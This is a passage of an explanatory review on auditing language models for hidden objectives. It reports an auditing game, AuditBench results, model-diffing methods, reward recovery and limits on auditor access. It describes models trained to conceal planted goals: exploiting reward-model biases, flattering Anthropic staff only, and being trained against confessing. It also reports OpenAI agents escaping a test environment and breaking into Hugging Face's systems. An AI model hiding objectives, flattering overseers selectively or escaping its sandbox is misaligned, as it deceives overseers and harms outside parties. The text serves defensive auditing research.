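| 2 | Model weights and training data | Unusual behaviours, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings to the model's replies, then a keyword search | 10 |
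| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents in the training data, where they made up only 0.01% of one collection. Team 3 had the model continue openings such as a hidden note about what it should remember not to mention. The replies mentioned reward models and an "Oxford study", which gave the team search terms. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours and couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained the model to show each one.

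This test may have been unusually easy for teams with the training data, because the documents described the flaws explicitly. Samuel Marks and colleagues also found that a simpler semantic search could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest team's solution.

None of the successful teams used reward recovery. They received the finished model but no version from before tuning, so they couldn't have made the usual comparison. With an earlier version and suitable prompts, IRL might have revealed a reward for chocolate in recipes. It would have been harder to discover that chocolate, code style and medical advice all had the same cause.

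In a control experiment, the researchers repeated the later training on a model that had never seen the invented documents, and it showed much less of the general objective. The same reward had therefore led to different goals, depending on what the model already knew. An auditor couldn't tell from even a perfect copy of that reward which of the two models they had.

### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

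AuditBench, introduced earlier, allows a broader comparison of auditing tools. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, and the AI agent can submit ten guesses about each model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, including ordinary conversation, sparse autoencoders and changes to the model's activations, but none used IRL.

One of the most successful prompt-generating tools made the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This helped the agent audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary conversation. But when the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

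An auditor could apply this idea to reward recovery by collecting pairs with prompts that the tuned model wrote. These prompts might cover situations that ordinary prompts would miss. Nobody seems to have tried this.

The benchmark results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

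The closest relative of reward recovery in this research is a method that Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed. It runs a tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and compares their *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token $v$ after the text $x$,

$$\ell_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x) - \ell_{\text{base}}(v \mid x) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x)}{\pi_0(v \mid x)} + c(x)$$

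The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every token at that position, so ranking tokens by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by the log-probability ratio. The method finds the tokens whose log-probability rose most at each position and counts how often each one appears. A model tuned on documents about baking might give the word "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text.

On models with planted biases, a single run of the method found words related to more than a third of the biases, without prompts aimed at them. So a goal that doesn't show up in sampled responses may still be detectable in the probabilities. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies such differences while generating text, so that an auditor can see unusual behaviour instead of inferring it from a list of words.

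Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple tools can often reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning from a model's activations. Kocher and colleagues made their task harder by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text during fine-tuning, and still found more relevant words than an earlier activation-based method did. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it's unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

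Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a replica of the hidden-objective model along with its datasets, so researchers could test IRL under the same conditions. The test would show whether IRL finds the individual flaws, and whether an auditor who sees the result can guess what connects them.

### What auditors can obtain in practice

Outside auditors often have much less access than these experiments assume. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. These investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any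 non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors can make up for limited access to a model's internals with more data or compute. They trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying all three resources. Data and compute mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had substituted false responses.

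More data can't replace a missing base model in reward recovery. With more samples from the tuned model, an auditor could estimate its behaviour more precisely, but not how tuning had changed it. The auditor could compare the tuned model with another company's open model, but the recovered reward would then include every difference between the two.

The proponents' best reply is that some auditors could get the access they need. Developers can keep copies of their models from before tuning, and Bou and colleagues count internal safety teams among their intended users. Evaluators embedded in a company might also get these copies. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards embedded evaluation. Embedded evaluators may be less independent than outside ones, however.

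Access to the original base model still wouldn't separate the rewards from different tuning stages. Many newer rewards also depend on facts outside the text. An answer of "42" should score 1 on one maths problem and 0 on another, and only running a program shows whether it passes its tests. Bou and colleagues' reward scores a response without its prompt, so it can't even give "42" different scores on the two maths problems.

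Their tests also used fairly small models and very short responses, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens and use several tools before it receives a score. Bou and colleagues report better results with a larger model, but longer tasks would still be a very different test.

Beigi and colleagues' more modest aim of explaining how behaviour changed could still be useful to developers. A developer could fit a separate reward to each stage of training. If the reward recovered from a stage meant to improve coding also favoured flattery, the developer would have reason to investigate, regardless of whether the flattery came from the training reward or was a side effect.
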